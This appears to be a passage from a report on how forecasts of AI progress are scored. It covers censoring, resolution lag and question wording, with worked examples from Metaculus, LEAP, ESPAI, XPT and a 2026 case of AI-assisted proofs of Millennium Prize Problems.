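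A simpler remedy is to score a question only when every possible answer could be known. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) recommends this for tests in which AI models "forecast" events that have already happened. One test set contained only questions that had resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, among them whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. A model can use this selection rule to infer that the answer is yes, because a no could not be confirmed until 2036. At least 3.8% of the questions in that set and at least 10% in another had this flaw. The flaw can also favour no. A question asked in 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100 could resolve before 2026 only if she died.

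In the 300-question example, this rule gives the correct answer of 40%, but it uses only the 100 oldest questions and requires waiting the full ten years.

### Scoring forecasts before the deadline

If the Kaplan–Meier estimate shows that 14% of milestones arrived within three years, whether that agrees with a 40% forecast for ten years depends on the assumed hazard. The forecast implies 14% within three years under a constant hazard, 4.5% under the rising Weibull curve used earlier (k = 2), and 24% under the falling one (k = 0.5). A deadline forecast therefore can't be checked early unless the forecaster states how the hazard changes over time.

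A date question with a full probability curve avoids this difficulty, but only if the scorer includes the milestones that haven't arrived. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, showed this with 10,000 simulated machine parts. One forecaster used the best available information correctly, while another had the same information but consistently predicted failures too early. After four months, about 21% of the parts had failed. Scored only on those parts, the forecaster who predicted early failures beat the correct one, with a CRPS of 0.237 against 0.315.

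Taggart and colleagues' remedy is to score every part but stop the CRPS at the date of evaluation, so it averages only over deadlines that have passed. With a cut-off at six months, the correct forecaster wins by 0.232 to 0.275. For AI, a forecaster who gave a milestone a high chance of arriving by now would lose points for every year it failed to arrive, and their probabilities for 2050 would not yet affect the score. Taggart and colleagues also proved that this method can score median dates fairly but not average dates, because the average depends on how late the latest arrivals will be.

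Their method needs the same cut-off for every question, but questions on a public platform open at different times. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) extends it to varying cut-offs, under an independence assumption similar to that of the Kaplan–Meier estimate.

### Whether Metaculus forecasts leaned early or late

*An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* (Dillon, 2021) is affected by the censoring problem. Only seven of 41 date questions about AI had resolved. Six of those seven milestones had arrived before the community's median date, and five of those six had arrived before its 25th-percentile date. Taken alone, these results suggest that forecasters expected AI to progress much too slowly.

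Dillon then checked how many of the 41 questions the community had expected to resolve by then. The table also shows the number of resolutions each group of forecasts implied.

| Chance the community gave of resolving by then | Questions | Resolved | Number the forecasts implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 75% | 5 | 2 | 3.75 to 5 |
| 50% to 75% | 2 | 1 | 1 to 1.5 |
| 25% to 50% | 4 | 1 | 1 to 2 |
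| Under 25% | 30 | 3 | 0 to 7.5 |

The forecasts in the first three rows implied at least 5.75 resolutions, and there were four. The same data now suggest that milestones arrived slightly later than forecasters expected. The difference is small, and commenters argued that one of the open questions in the top row should already have resolved.

The 41 questions that asked whether a development would happen by a deadline show the same pattern. The community's median probabilities added up to 17.5 expected yes answers, and there were 11. If the questions were independent, the chance of 11 or fewer would have been 2.5%, but Dillon warns that they are not. The median question lasted only 77 days, so this result is weak evidence about forecasts over decades. Censoring can't explain the shortfall, because it produces too many yes answers.

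Fewer of those questions came out yes than forecast, partly for reasons unrelated to AI ability. Sometimes nobody tried the task, or a system met the technical standard but its makers had not submitted it to a journal, which the question required.

### How question writers choose the score

The share of questions that resolve no depends largely on the deadlines the question writers chose. A milestone with a constant hazard of 5% a year has a 5% chance of meeting a one-year deadline and a 78% chance of meeting a 30-year one. A forecaster who knows the hazard exactly expects a Brier score of 0.05 on the one-year question, 0.17 on the 30-year question and 0.25 on one with a 14-year deadline. These scores reflect how hard each question is, so they can't be used to compare forecasters who answered different questions.

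If most deadlines are short, forecasters who lean towards late dates will also score well. In Dillon's sample, 27% of deadline questions resolved yes. Someone who gave that probability to every question would have scored 0.196, slightly better than the community's 0.203. Nobody could have known the 27% in advance, but the comparison shows that the score is a poor measure of whether forecasters could tell which questions were more likely to resolve yes.

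The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) collected forecasts from 169 experts and superforecasters in 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that predicts no change, partly because many of the 38 resolved questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen.

A platform can avoid deadlines by asking for a quantity on a fixed date, such as the best score on a test by June 30. These questions resolve on that date whether progress was fast or slow, so none are censored. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed 69 resolved questions from a tournament with prize money. Overall, the outcomes fell evenly across the percentiles of the forecasts, as they should if the forecasts were unbiased.

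But that overall balance combined opposite errors, and their direction depended on how a question measured progress. AI systems scored higher on benchmarks (standard tests of ability) than forecasters expected, while computing power and the number of research papers grew less than expected. When an outcome fell below the median forecast, it was usually below the 10th percentile too. Prieto doubts that some of the other measures are very informative about AI. One counted the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations.

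### Scoring the 2016 survey of AI researchers

Levermore (2023) compared the 2016 ESPAI survey's forecasts for 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry and writing Python code, with what laboratories had publicly achieved by February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. ESPAI counts a task as feasible if a laboratory could build the system within a year, so Levermore used the forecasts for 5.5 years after the survey. He judged that laboratories had achieved ten of the tasks and that respondents had expected about nine.

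The Brier score was 0.21. It would have been 0.26 if every date had been 1.5 times as far away (Levermore's main text gives 0.27) and 0.29 if every date had been sooner by the same factor. Shuffling the forecasts among the tasks gave 0.31, so respondents had some idea which tasks would come first.

The scoring method makes later dates look worse than they should. Levermore rounded each forecast down to the last of the three fixed probabilities it had reached. Many tasks had a 10% chance by year 5 and a 50% chance by year 10, so they counted as 10% at year 5.5. If the dates are 1.5 times as far away, the 10% date moves to year 7.5. The published scores for later dates match a calculation that sets the chance at year 5.5 to zero. In that calculation, five of the ten achieved tasks drop to zero, and each receives the maximum penalty.

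A smoother method draws a curve through each task's three medians, assuming a constant hazard between them. It gives scores of 0.22 for the survey's dates, 0.23 for dates 1.5 times as far away and 0.27 for dates 1.5 times sooner. These scores are some evidence against much earlier dates and almost none against somewhat later ones. The 32 tasks are also far from independent. Levermore judged that progress had been faster than expected in writing text and code, and slower in games and robotics.

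Levermore left out the fixed-years answers because their earliest date, ten years after the survey, had not yet passed. A reader suggested using these answers to estimate probabilities for 2023 by assuming a constant hazard rate, and expected them to score worse because fixed years usually produce later dates. Levermore was not convinced that this pattern held for these tasks. Of ten tasks he sampled, fixed years gave later dates for five, the same date for three and earlier dates for two.

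Nobody in the exchange did the calculation, and it might not have settled the matter, as the answers about AI writing a top-forty song show. Respondents given fixed probabilities put a 50% chance at year 10, while those given fixed years put the chance by then at 27.5%. At a constant hazard, 27.5% by year 10 implies 16% by year 5.5. The fixed-probabilities answers give 15% by the same date, because those respondents put a 10% chance at year 5. Assuming a constant hazard would have removed nearly all the difference between the framings.

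The ten-year date passed in mid-2026, so researchers can now compare the two framings without assuming a hazard rate. For the song, the 50% answer gets a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better) whether or not the task was feasible by then. The 27.5% answer gets 0.53 if it was feasible and 0.08 if it wasn't. Over many tasks with answers like these, the fixed-years half would have the better average score if fewer than about 39% of the tasks had become feasible.

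### Benchmark forecasts from 2021 to 2024

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks on June 30 of each of the next four years. Paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted that the best score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, would rise from 6.9% to 12.7% by June 2022. Steinhardt (2022) reports in *AI forecasting one year in* that the actual score was 50.3%. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, they forecast 57% and the result was 68%. Progress was also somewhat faster than expected in recognising actions in video, but slower than expected in resisting images designed to fool a classifier.

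The MATH result came out on the day the question resolved. One day earlier the record was about 7%, so the same forecast would have been too high. A question about a quantity's value on a fixed date has no censoring, but a single release can still reverse the direction of the forecast's error. The timing only partly explains the miss, though. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, to predict the MATH score for 2026, and the 50.3% reached four years earlier was near the 75th percentile of that forecast.

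Forecasts were better overall the next year. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports a MATH score of 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast from the previous July. The MMLU result was at his 66th percentile, and the Metaculus community did about as well as he did. Hypermind's forecasters again missed the MMLU result by a wide margin. Steinhardt attributed part of the experts' improvement to their having written down numbers with some incentive to be right, whereas the forecasts he had heard the year before came from informal conversations.

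He also ranked the XPT's AI experts above its superforecasters, though he had to use newer Metaculus forecasts in place of outcomes that were not yet known. Later outcomes supported his ranking. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
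| QuALITY score (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The Olympiad question asked in which year AI would win gold. It could enter the table by 2025 only because AI won early, while the benchmark questions would have resolved in any case. Without the Olympiad row, the averages are 30% for experts and 12% for superforecasters, so censoring accounts for only a small part of the underestimate.

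The same people expected too much progress in climate technology, so they were not simply cautious about technology in general. They forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

### Forecasts of AI in 2025

Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked 421 people to forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI compared their forecasts with the outcomes. Some respondents also gave 80% intervals, which should contain the outcome 80% of the time.

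| Question | Value given to respondents | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals that contained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
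| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming computers and technology as the top US problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

(Epoch first recorded 66.3% for OSWorld, so the share of intervals in that row may refer to the old figure.)

Across all seven questions, 77% of the intervals contained the outcome, close to the intended 80%. The medians for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, but the FrontierMath median combined two groups that erred in opposite directions. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, with a FrontierMath score of about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the final result among respondents who answered before the announcement, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards.

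Outdated starting values partly explain the two largest underestimates. The survey told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%, but a US government institute had already measured 45%, as Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) later acknowledged in *AI 2025 Forecasts*. The survey's starting value for revenue used OpenAI's August 2024 figure, but the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Revenue then grew 4.8-fold. Epoch AI calculated that even tripling the correct figure, at the high end of what respondents expected, would have given only $19.2 billion.

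The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were in four areas.

| Change in rating by the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, from low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Model autonomy, from low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, from medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
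| Persuasion, from medium to high | 40% | None (OpenAI dropped the category) | |

The average of the three scores is 0.26, slightly worse than always answering 50%. This result depends on how the third row, the question about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, is scored. OpenAI changed its rating system in April 2025, and in May Binksmith and colleagues wrote that the question would count as ambiguous for that reason. Epoch AI later scored it as yes because GPT-5.2 seemed to meet the original description of a high rating. If it counts as ambiguous, the average falls to 0.14 and the forecasts look good. The cybersecurity and autonomy questions had already resolved yes by that May, and neither could have resolved no before December 31.

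A year of scored forecasts did little to settle the disagreement about timelines. Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 and those who expected it later scored about equally well on the five benchmarks, and the small difference between them could easily be due to chance. In the XPT, which covered a longer period, accuracy on short-run questions likewise had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of the risks humanity faces by 2100. People can agree on next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about when HLMI will arrive, because they draw different conclusions from those scores.

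## One milestone under several resolution rules

In autumn 2026 AI solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute (CMI) announced in May 2000 with a $1 million prize for solving each. Several groups of forecasters had already estimated when AI would reach this milestone. Their estimates ranged from a 50% chance by 2050 to about a one-in-three chance before 2030. These estimates differ partly because of their resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether and when a forecasting question counts as answered.

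### Two proofs and no prizes

The Navier–Stokes problem is whether the standard equations of fluid motion can break down even when the motion starts smoothly. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented a proof that they can, by showing that a fluid starting at rest under a smooth force can reach unbounded speed in a finite time. A group of about 10,000 AI agents working at once found the proof 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents. Writing and checking the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step, took another 17 hours.

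On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. He developed it with Claude, the company's AI model. The volunteer communities that maintain Lean verified the proof the next day, according to MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems*. The written explanation is more than 250,000 pages long.

The Clay Mathematics Institute (CMI) has not awarded a prize for the Riemann hypothesis or Navier–Stokes. Under its published rules (Clay Mathematics Institute, 2022), it may award one only if a "Qualifying Outlet" has published the solution, at least two years have passed since then, and mathematicians around the world generally accept it. CMI alone decides whether the last condition holds, and it does not explain its decisions to the people whose work it evaluates. MathWorld now gives each problem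 two statuses, one from CMI and one for the mathematics. In late November, the CMI status was "active" for both problems, while the mathematical status was "solved" for the Riemann hypothesis and "proposed solution" for Navier–Stokes.

The resolution lag is the time between an achievement and its recognition under the resolution criteria. For the Riemann hypothesis, the lag was one day under a rule that accepts a computer check and will be at least two years under CMI's rule. The CMI lag could be much longer. Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture, the only problem CMI has so far recognised as solved, in preprints of 2002 and 2003, and CMI announced the prize in 2010.

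The Clay Mathematics Institute (CMI) has shown no wish to hurry. On December 4, its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) acknowledged the formal verification of the Riemann proof but described the path to "rigorous human understanding" as arduous. CMI wrote the rules when computers were far less able to check proofs, but it still defends their principles, which concern broad acceptance as well as correctness. A proof that a machine has checked but few people understand meets only the correctness part of that standard.

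### Five questions about the same milestone

In October 2023, ESPAI respondents gave even odds that AI could feasibly solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of these within 27 years, or by 2050. Under the survey's one-year standard for feasibility, OpenAI's proof suggests the milestone was feasible by September 2025, before anyone had seen an AI do it. A feasibility question can therefore have a negative resolution lag, meaning that the milestone becomes feasible before there is evidence of it.

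The proof came less than three years into those 27 years. Under a constant hazard, a median of 27 years implies a 7% chance of arrival that early. With the gently rising hazard that fits the survey's fixed-probabilities answers about HLMI, the chance is about 4%. The forecast clearly missed, though this is only one milestone.

Manifold, a site where people trade on forecasts with play money, hosted the market *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* Mathematicians must accept the proof, but the market dates the event by the paper's first public release. In July 2025, traders gave a 31% chance to 2025–2029 and 33% to 2030–2034.

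The LEAP panel, also in 2025, estimated the chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of the problems by 2027, 2030 and 2040. For this question, a problem counts as solved when CMI recognises the solution. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median forecast for 2030 was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters.

A stricter Metaculus question, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), opened in October 2024. It requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed mathematics journal to publish the result. In June 2026 the median date was December 2035, with a 26.5% chance before 2030.

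The fifth question concerns only when the prize is awarded, regardless of who or what solves the problem. In June 2026, traders' prices on Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* implied a 38% chance of an award before 2030 and a 58% chance before 2035.

| Question | Forecast | What counts | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, 2023 | 50% by 2050 | A leading laboratory could do it within a year | Reached |
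| Manifold, July 2025 | 31% for 2025–2029 | Release of a paper that mathematicians accept | Two releases in 2026, with acceptance still to be judged |
| LEAP, 2025 | 20.4% by 2030 (experts) | AI at least substantially assists and CMI recognises the solution | Out of reach for 2027, open for 2030 and 2040 |
| Metaculus, June 2026 | Median of December 2035 | AI works independently and a journal publishes | Depends on a journal and on a ruling about independence |
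| Solflare, June 2026 | 38% before 2030 | CMI awards a prize | No award, and none possible before 2028 for a 2026 proof |

### The arithmetic of a two-year wait

Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster who also works on LEAP, found the two-year rule while preparing an answer. For CMI to recognise a solution by the end of 2027, someone would have had to publish it by the end of 2025, and CMI would have had to act as soon as the wait ended. Mayland therefore gave 2% for 2027, but his forecasts of 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040 were much higher than the panel's.

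Mayland's three numbers imply a hazard of 0.9% a year until the end of 2027 and 16% a year for the next three years. Almost all of that jump comes from the resolution rule rather than from an expected leap in AI's ability. Moving the whole curve two years earlier gives the chance that someone has published a solution by each date, and the hazard is then a steady 16% a year from 2026 to 2028.

The same shift turns the experts' answer for 2030 into a forecast about the proof itself. A 20.4% chance corresponds to an accumulated hazard of 0.228. If recognition takes exactly two years, all of that hazard falls before the end of 2028. The panel answered in the second half of 2025, so counting from October leaves 3.25 years and a constant hazard of 7.0% a year. Over the 5.25 years to the end of 2030 this adds up to 0.369, which is a 31% chance of a proof. (Counting from July gives 30%.)

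The table shows each answer with the shift applied, assuming a constant hazard between consecutive deadlines. It includes the experts' median for 2040, which was 60%.

| Forecaster and deadline | Chance of recognition by then | Implied chance of a published solution by then |
|---|---|---|
| Mayland, 2027 | 2% | 29% |
| Mayland, 2030 | 40% | 52% |
| Mayland, 2040 | 80% | 84% |
| Median expert, 2030 | 20.4% | 31% |
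| Median expert, 2040 | 60% | 65% |

A fixed lag matters most when the deadline is near. It lowers Mayland's answer by 27 percentage points for 2027 but by only four for 2040.

The lag also affects the shape of the curve inferred from the answers. Taken at face value, the experts' medians imply a hazard of 4.3% a year up to 2030 and 6.9% a year in the following decade, so the panel seems to expect progress to speed up. After the two-year shift, the rates are 7.0% and 6.9%, which is practically constant. The typical expert may have allowed for the rule, but this may also be a coincidence, since the experts disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave 30% or less for 2040, and another quarter gave 81% or more.

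The 31% depends on the assumed hazard as well as on the lag. If the hazard grows in proportion to time, the experts' 20.4% implies a 45% chance of a proof by the end of 2030, because much of the risk comes in the last two years. If the hazard declines over time, as in the Weibull curve with a shape of 0.5, the chance is 25%.

Two years is also only the minimum lag. The wait starts when a qualifying outlet publishes the solution, so refereeing adds time before it, and CMI may take longer than two years to reach a decision. A total lag of three years would raise the implied chance of a proof to 41%, and four years would raise it to 62%. With a lag of seven years, as for the Poincaré conjecture, recognition by 2030 would require a solution from 2023, so a forecaster who expected that lag could not have answered 20.4%.

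Mayland thought the fine print might explain why the panel's forecasts were so much lower than his own. But some panelists may never have read CMI's rules. If they ignored the lag, 20.4% was their estimate of the chance of a proof by 2030, and converting it to 31% would misstate their view. Asking each panelist for both the date of the proof and the date of its recognition would distinguish the two cases, which the published medians cannot do.

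Resolution lag accounts for much of the difference between LEAP and Manifold. Assuming no lag, the LEAP experts' answer implies a 17% chance of a solution by the end of 2029, compared with the Manifold traders' 31%. Assuming a two-year lag, it implies 26%. Different people gave the two forecasts, and LEAP's rule is easier to meet because AI only needs to assist, so the comparison can't show what explains the remaining five points.

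The prize market seems to have taken less account of the rule. In June 2026 its prices implied a 13% chance of an award before 2028, although that required a solution already in print by the end of 2025 and no plausible candidate existed. The price for an award before 2029 was 33%, which required someone to publish a solution by the end of 2026 and CMI to recognise it within the following two years. Extending the deadline by another year added only five points. The 13% price suggests that many traders were forecasting when a proof would appear, not when the prize would be awarded. The 33% price might instead have reflected an unusually high opinion of AI's prospects in the second half of 2026, which events would have borne out.

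Since September, LEAP's question for 2030 has depended mainly on people who check and publish mathematics. Its answer will probably be yes if a qualifying outlet publishes either solution by the end of 2028, mathematicians accept it, and CMI acts within the following two years. Outlets therefore have about 27 months from the Navier–Stokes announcement to publish that solution, and about 25 months from the Riemann announcement to publish the other. Better AI could still help by shortening or explaining the proofs, but the question was about a different achievement.

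### Who solved it, and what counts as solving

Even after a journal publishes one of the proofs, forecasters may disagree about the answer, because the questions set different standards for AI's role.

The Metaculus question needs an AI "operating independently". OpenAI's staff chose the problem and gave groups of agents different versions of it. They also used an AI tool to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The group that succeeded had this kind of guidance. The paper acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models worked together, according to the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026). Alpöge's part in the Riemann proof was larger. He wrote that he had steered the work towards combining two existing ideas, and that near the end Claude "far outpaced" him. Either proof could meet or fail the Metaculus requirement,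 depending on how strictly a reader interprets "independently".

LEAP's "substantially assist" is easier to meet, but it requires judging what would have happened without AI. Five mathematicians in the relevant field would have to agree that the AI's part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". The last condition may be hard to judge for the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that the mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo has a separate 940-page attempt, which by his own account is far from ready. If someone later completes a human proof, the five experts would have to decide whether it shows that the AI's part could have been produced without the AI.

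Another AI result shows how broadly "assist" could be read. The Yang–Mills problem asks for a rigorous construction of a quantum theory and a proof that the theory has a "mass gap". In October 2026 OpenAI announced such a construction, and a group of specialists confirmed it, but nobody has yet proved the mass gap. If mathematicians later prove it by hand using OpenAI's construction, the LEAP question could resolve yes because of work AI did years earlier.

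The market shown on Solflare has a different problem, because its rules require "a positive proof as originally stated" and exclude a counterexample or disproof. CMI's official wording of the Navier–Stokes problem allows four answers. Two say that solutions stay smooth, and two say that they break down. OpenAI proved both breakdown statements, so CMI could award a prize for Navier–Stokes while traders argued about whether it counted. A prize for the Riemann hypothesis would not raise this problem.

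The Metaculus question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) asks only about authorship, not dates. In November 2025, its 230 forecasters gave a 38% chance. AI did much of the work on both leading candidates, so the answer now depends little on which problem is officially solved first. It still depends on whether people count a proof developed jointly with Alpöge as a solution "by AI".

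That forecast also fits poorly with two others that Metaculus displayed beside it. One put the median date for the next solution, by anyone, at September 2031, with a quarter of the probability before October 2028. A constant hazard between those dates gives about a 37% chance of a solution before 2030. The stricter question about independent AI gave more than a 25% chance for the same period. Together they imply that AI would account for over two-thirds of solutions before 2030. But a 38% chance of AI being first overall leaves at most 13 percentage points for later years, or about a fifth of the remaining cases. Probably nobody expects AI's contribution to mathematics to shrink after 2030. The three questions had 20, 61 and 230 forecasters, and the different mix of people probably explains most of the conflict.

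### What forecasters said just before

Only days before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, Metaculus's central estimate for a proof was still 2035, and about a month before that the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 (Häggström 2026, *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*). Mowshowitz adds that the Metaculus date had been in the 2040s as recently as July. Because many users do not keep their forecasts up to date, he thinks the real expectation was somewhat earlier than 2035, but nowhere near 2026.

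Those forecasts had moved in the right direction, but too slowly to keep up with events. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts on open problems, one of them about a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's account of the discovery begins with a result from that release and ends on November 16, less than six weeks later. When forecasters update only every few months, a site's combined forecast can hardly reflect a change that takes six weeks.

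Mowshowitz also reports that someone asked Claude for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window. Claude answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". A constant hazard with a median in mid-2035 would have given about 0.9%. Claude's number fits that median only if the hazard rises steeply, with a Weibull shape of about 1.7. Part of the error came from not considering that someone might be asking because a proof already existed, which a question's date and wording can indicate.

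Forecasts for any Millennium problem were closer, and they depended heavily on the exact question. *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, by the Metaculus users clearthis and Caracoa, had a July 2025 deadline, and the community gave 1%. The deadline passed without a solution. Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* stood at 58% after closing to new forecasts in January 2025. The date question with a median of September 2031 put only about a quarter of its probability before October 2028, so the deadline question produced the earlier forecast, the reverse of the pattern among AI researchers. This is weak evidence about framing because the two questions drew different forecasters at different times. The meaning of the 58% forecast also depends on whether "solved" means proved, which has happened, or recognised by CMI, which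 can't happen before 2028.

The forecast on the stricter Metaculus question barely changed over a year of progress. Its median was December 2033 in January 2025, when 14 people had answered, and August 2035 in August 2025. The probability of a solution before 2030 fell from 39.3% to 26.8% between those dates and was 26.5% in June 2026. Since ten fewer months remained by then, the nearly unchanged probability implies that the hazard had risen from 7.1% to 8.7% a year. Forecasters may have become slightly more optimistic about AI, but it is at least as likely that few of them had returned to the question. The question's range of dates also begins in 2030, so it would record a solution in 2027 and one in 2029 identically.

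The best-timed forecast came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, a competitor of OpenAI. At the start of 2025 he said that the company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem, which would mean around mid-2026. Press reports later suggested that it was working on Navier–Stokes. OpenAI solved the problem in September 2026. Mayland considered whether Hassabis's remark was exaggerated, then gave it more weight than anything else in his forecast. That judgment served him well, though laboratory leaders make many predictions and one success is little evidence about the rest.

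The Riemann proof also moved a market on P versus NP, the best-known problem that remains open. Within a week, the price for a resolution before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%, which Mowshowitz considers an overreaction. The same traders gave 16% for the 37 days left in 2026. The two prices imply that the hazard rate in those 37 days was about three times as high as in 2027. A rumour of an imminent announcement could justify that difference. Otherwise, it looks like traders priced each deadline separately.

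### When a panel's vote decides the answer

The five mathematicians in LEAP's Millennium question would settle only one of its conditions, but another LEAP question from 2025 depended entirely on a vote. It described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would then choose each description as the best match. The average expert answered 23% for rapid and 28% for slow. The Institute first reported the 23% predicted vote share as "a 23% chance" of the rapid scenario, in which, for example, AI outperforms any human software engineer.

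Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that an expected share of votes is not a probability. A candidate predicted to win 55% of the vote might have a 70% or 90% chance of winning. Similarly, a panelist who is 51% sure that 30% of colleagues will choose "slow" should write 30%, and so should one who is 99% sure.

The size of the difference depends on how well a respondent expects the panel to judge. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. The average expected share is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 10%, or 28%. The most likely share is 10%, because by their estimate progress will probably not be rapid. The same belief about AI can therefore lead to an answer of 23%, 28% or 10%, and the best one depends on the scoring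 rule. The average is best under squared error, and the median, which here is 10%, is best under absolute error.

Inferring a respondent's belief from their answer is just as uncertain. If they answered with the average, a reply of 23% implies a 23% chance of rapid progress only if they expected the panel to make no mistakes. With the 10% error rate in the example, it implies about 16%, and with a 20% error rate, 5%.

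Bouchard also imagined asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain Icelandic volcano has erupted since the question was asked. The volcanologists would agree on the facts, so the share would be close to 0% or 100%, and Bouchard could not see how to recover a probability from the answers. Squared-error scoring makes this possible, because someone who gives an eruption a 49% chance minimises their expected squared error by answering 49%, though the actual share will almost certainly be different. The Institute's first reading is therefore correct in one special case, where respondents expect a unanimous panel and know to report an average. It fails where panelists will disagree about what they see, which is likely for a description of AI progress in general.

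One of the LEAP report's authors defended the design, replying that a question about the panel's future choice can be scored, so respondents can be paid for accuracy, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". That is a good reason to ask about the vote, but it does not justify reporting the answer as a probability. On December 2, 2025, after further argument from the blogger titotal, Bouchard noted that the Institute had corrected its report. The report now gives the average expert's view that "23% of LEAP panelists will say" the state of AI best matches the rapid scenario.

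Bouchard had two other complaints. The first was that the summary had dropped the phrase "best matching." Someone who expects AI to fall just short of the rapid scenario could still choose that scenario as the closest of the three. The author agreed and promised to restore the phrase.

The second complaint was about the slow scenario, in which, by 2030, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Bouchard thought this a high floor, and argued that presenting it as the slowest option would push respondents towards expecting more progress. The author replied that the option also covers anything slower, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already arrived. LEAP used only one version of the descriptions, so it is unclear whether they shifted the answers. To show how large such effects can be, Bouchard cited an earlier Institute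 survey about human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when people gave a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they gave odds and saw examples of rare events such as lightning strikes. The author considered this a problem of measuring very small probabilities, separate from ordinary framing, and said that LEAP would run its own tests of wording.

The events of 2026 have made a future vote harder to predict. In the slow scenario, scientific breakthroughs still come almost entirely from laboratories run by people, and AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems. This no longer describes mathematics. But the scenario also has household robots that load a dishwasher more slowly than a person, which could still be accurate in 2030. A panelist that year would have to decide whether to give more weight to AI's mathematical proofs or to the slow robots, and a forecaster today has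 to guess how several hundred panelists will decide.
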